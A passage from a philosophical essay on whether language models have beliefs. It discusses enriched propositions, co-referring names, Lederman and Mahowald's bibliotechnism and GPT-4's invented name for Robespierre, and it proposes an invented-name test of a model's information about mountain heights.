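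Chalmers tries to serve both purposes with *enriched propositions*, which include a way of thinking of a thing and the thing itself. Credence depends on the way of thinking, while chance depends on the thing. He wants to keep them together because of Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which someone who knows the chance of an event should, under certain conditions, have an equal credence in it. It would be hard to explain why if chances and credences had unrelated objects. He leaves open whether any single object can play every role we want objects of belief to play.

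Sometimes one task needs both kinds of content. Welfare economists often hold that we should prefer one policy to another if it gives everyone at least as good prospects and gives someone better ones. Mahtani argues that a person's prospects may depend on how we refer to him, and that the principle is therefore incoherent as it stands. If a model gave different estimates of a policy's benefits for "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair", two names for the same man, its ranking of policies might depend on which name it was given. Its user cares about what happens to the man, but the model can only estimate this using one of his names.

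If Fitts is right that the items in a credence function belong to the theorist's picture, researchers can choose the items that suit their purpose. Elga and Rayo also allow that different theoretical contexts may need different access tables. But researchers should choose before they see the results. If they grouped the sentences that got similar numbers and separated the rest, any model would seem to have stable beliefs.

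### If models have no beliefs

All five notions presuppose that the model believes something. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) examines *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If this view is right, a model has no contents of its own, so there is no fact about whether S1 and S3 have the same content for it.

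The text a model produces could still be meaningful. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to Shakespeare because its words come from an author who was referring to him. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning *derivative*. They extend the idea to new sentences by arguing that a model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. If the wind happened to form the same words in sand, the marks would mean nothing, because they would have no such connection to anyone's writing. For a bibliotechnist, S1 and S3 mean whatever they mean to people, and the gap between their probabilities is evidence about the training and the text, not about a belief.

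Lederman and Mahowald defend this account of new sentences but aren't convinced of bibliotechnism as a whole, because models also seem to invent names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no one uses it for him in the training text, so the reference can't have come from there.

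Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the missing intention could come from the people who rate a model's answers, its creators, whoever wrote the prompt, or the reader, and they find a problem with each. Raters can't be essential if a model trained without human feedback could do the task, as Lederman and Mahowald expect it could. Creators may only have wanted a tool for measuring the probabilities of sentences. The prompt's writer doesn't seem essential either, because the name would still seem to refer if a random process had produced the same prompt. Appealing to readers looks more promising, but it makes meaning too easy to achieve. If a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, yet it wouldn't be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions,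 though they have some sympathy with the reply that these names don't refer to anything.

Wording-sensitivity is weaker evidence against beliefs than it may seem. Lederman and Mahowald say that for an interpretationist, an explanation is good if its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. We attribute beliefs to people even though those beliefs don't explain their shivering or slips of the tongue. On this view, a model with local inconsistencies might still have many beliefs, though one that contradicted itself on every subject would have none. The difference between 0.97 for S1 and 0.88 for S3 would barely affect our predictions of what a model will say about mountains.

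Hofweber and colleagues raise the intermediate possibility that a model has beliefs, but the probabilities it computes don't measure how strongly it holds them. We would still need to decide whether S1 and S3 have the same content, but the gap between their probabilities might not be a difference in belief. A model that asserted both sentences and relied on both when giving advice could believe them equally.

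Invented names could also help separate a model's information from familiar wordings. A researcher could ask a model to make up a name for a famous mountain and describe it without giving its height or any of its real names, then use the new name to ask whether the mountain is higher than K2. Since the training text doesn't use that name for the mountain, the answer can't come from how often people write the sentence. If the model gave about the same probability with the invented name as with the real one, for many mountains both higher and lower than K2, its information about their heights would not be tied to particular strings. A bibliotechnist could reply that the model was imitating how people talk about things they have renamed, but the imitation would have to depend on which mountain the model had renamed.
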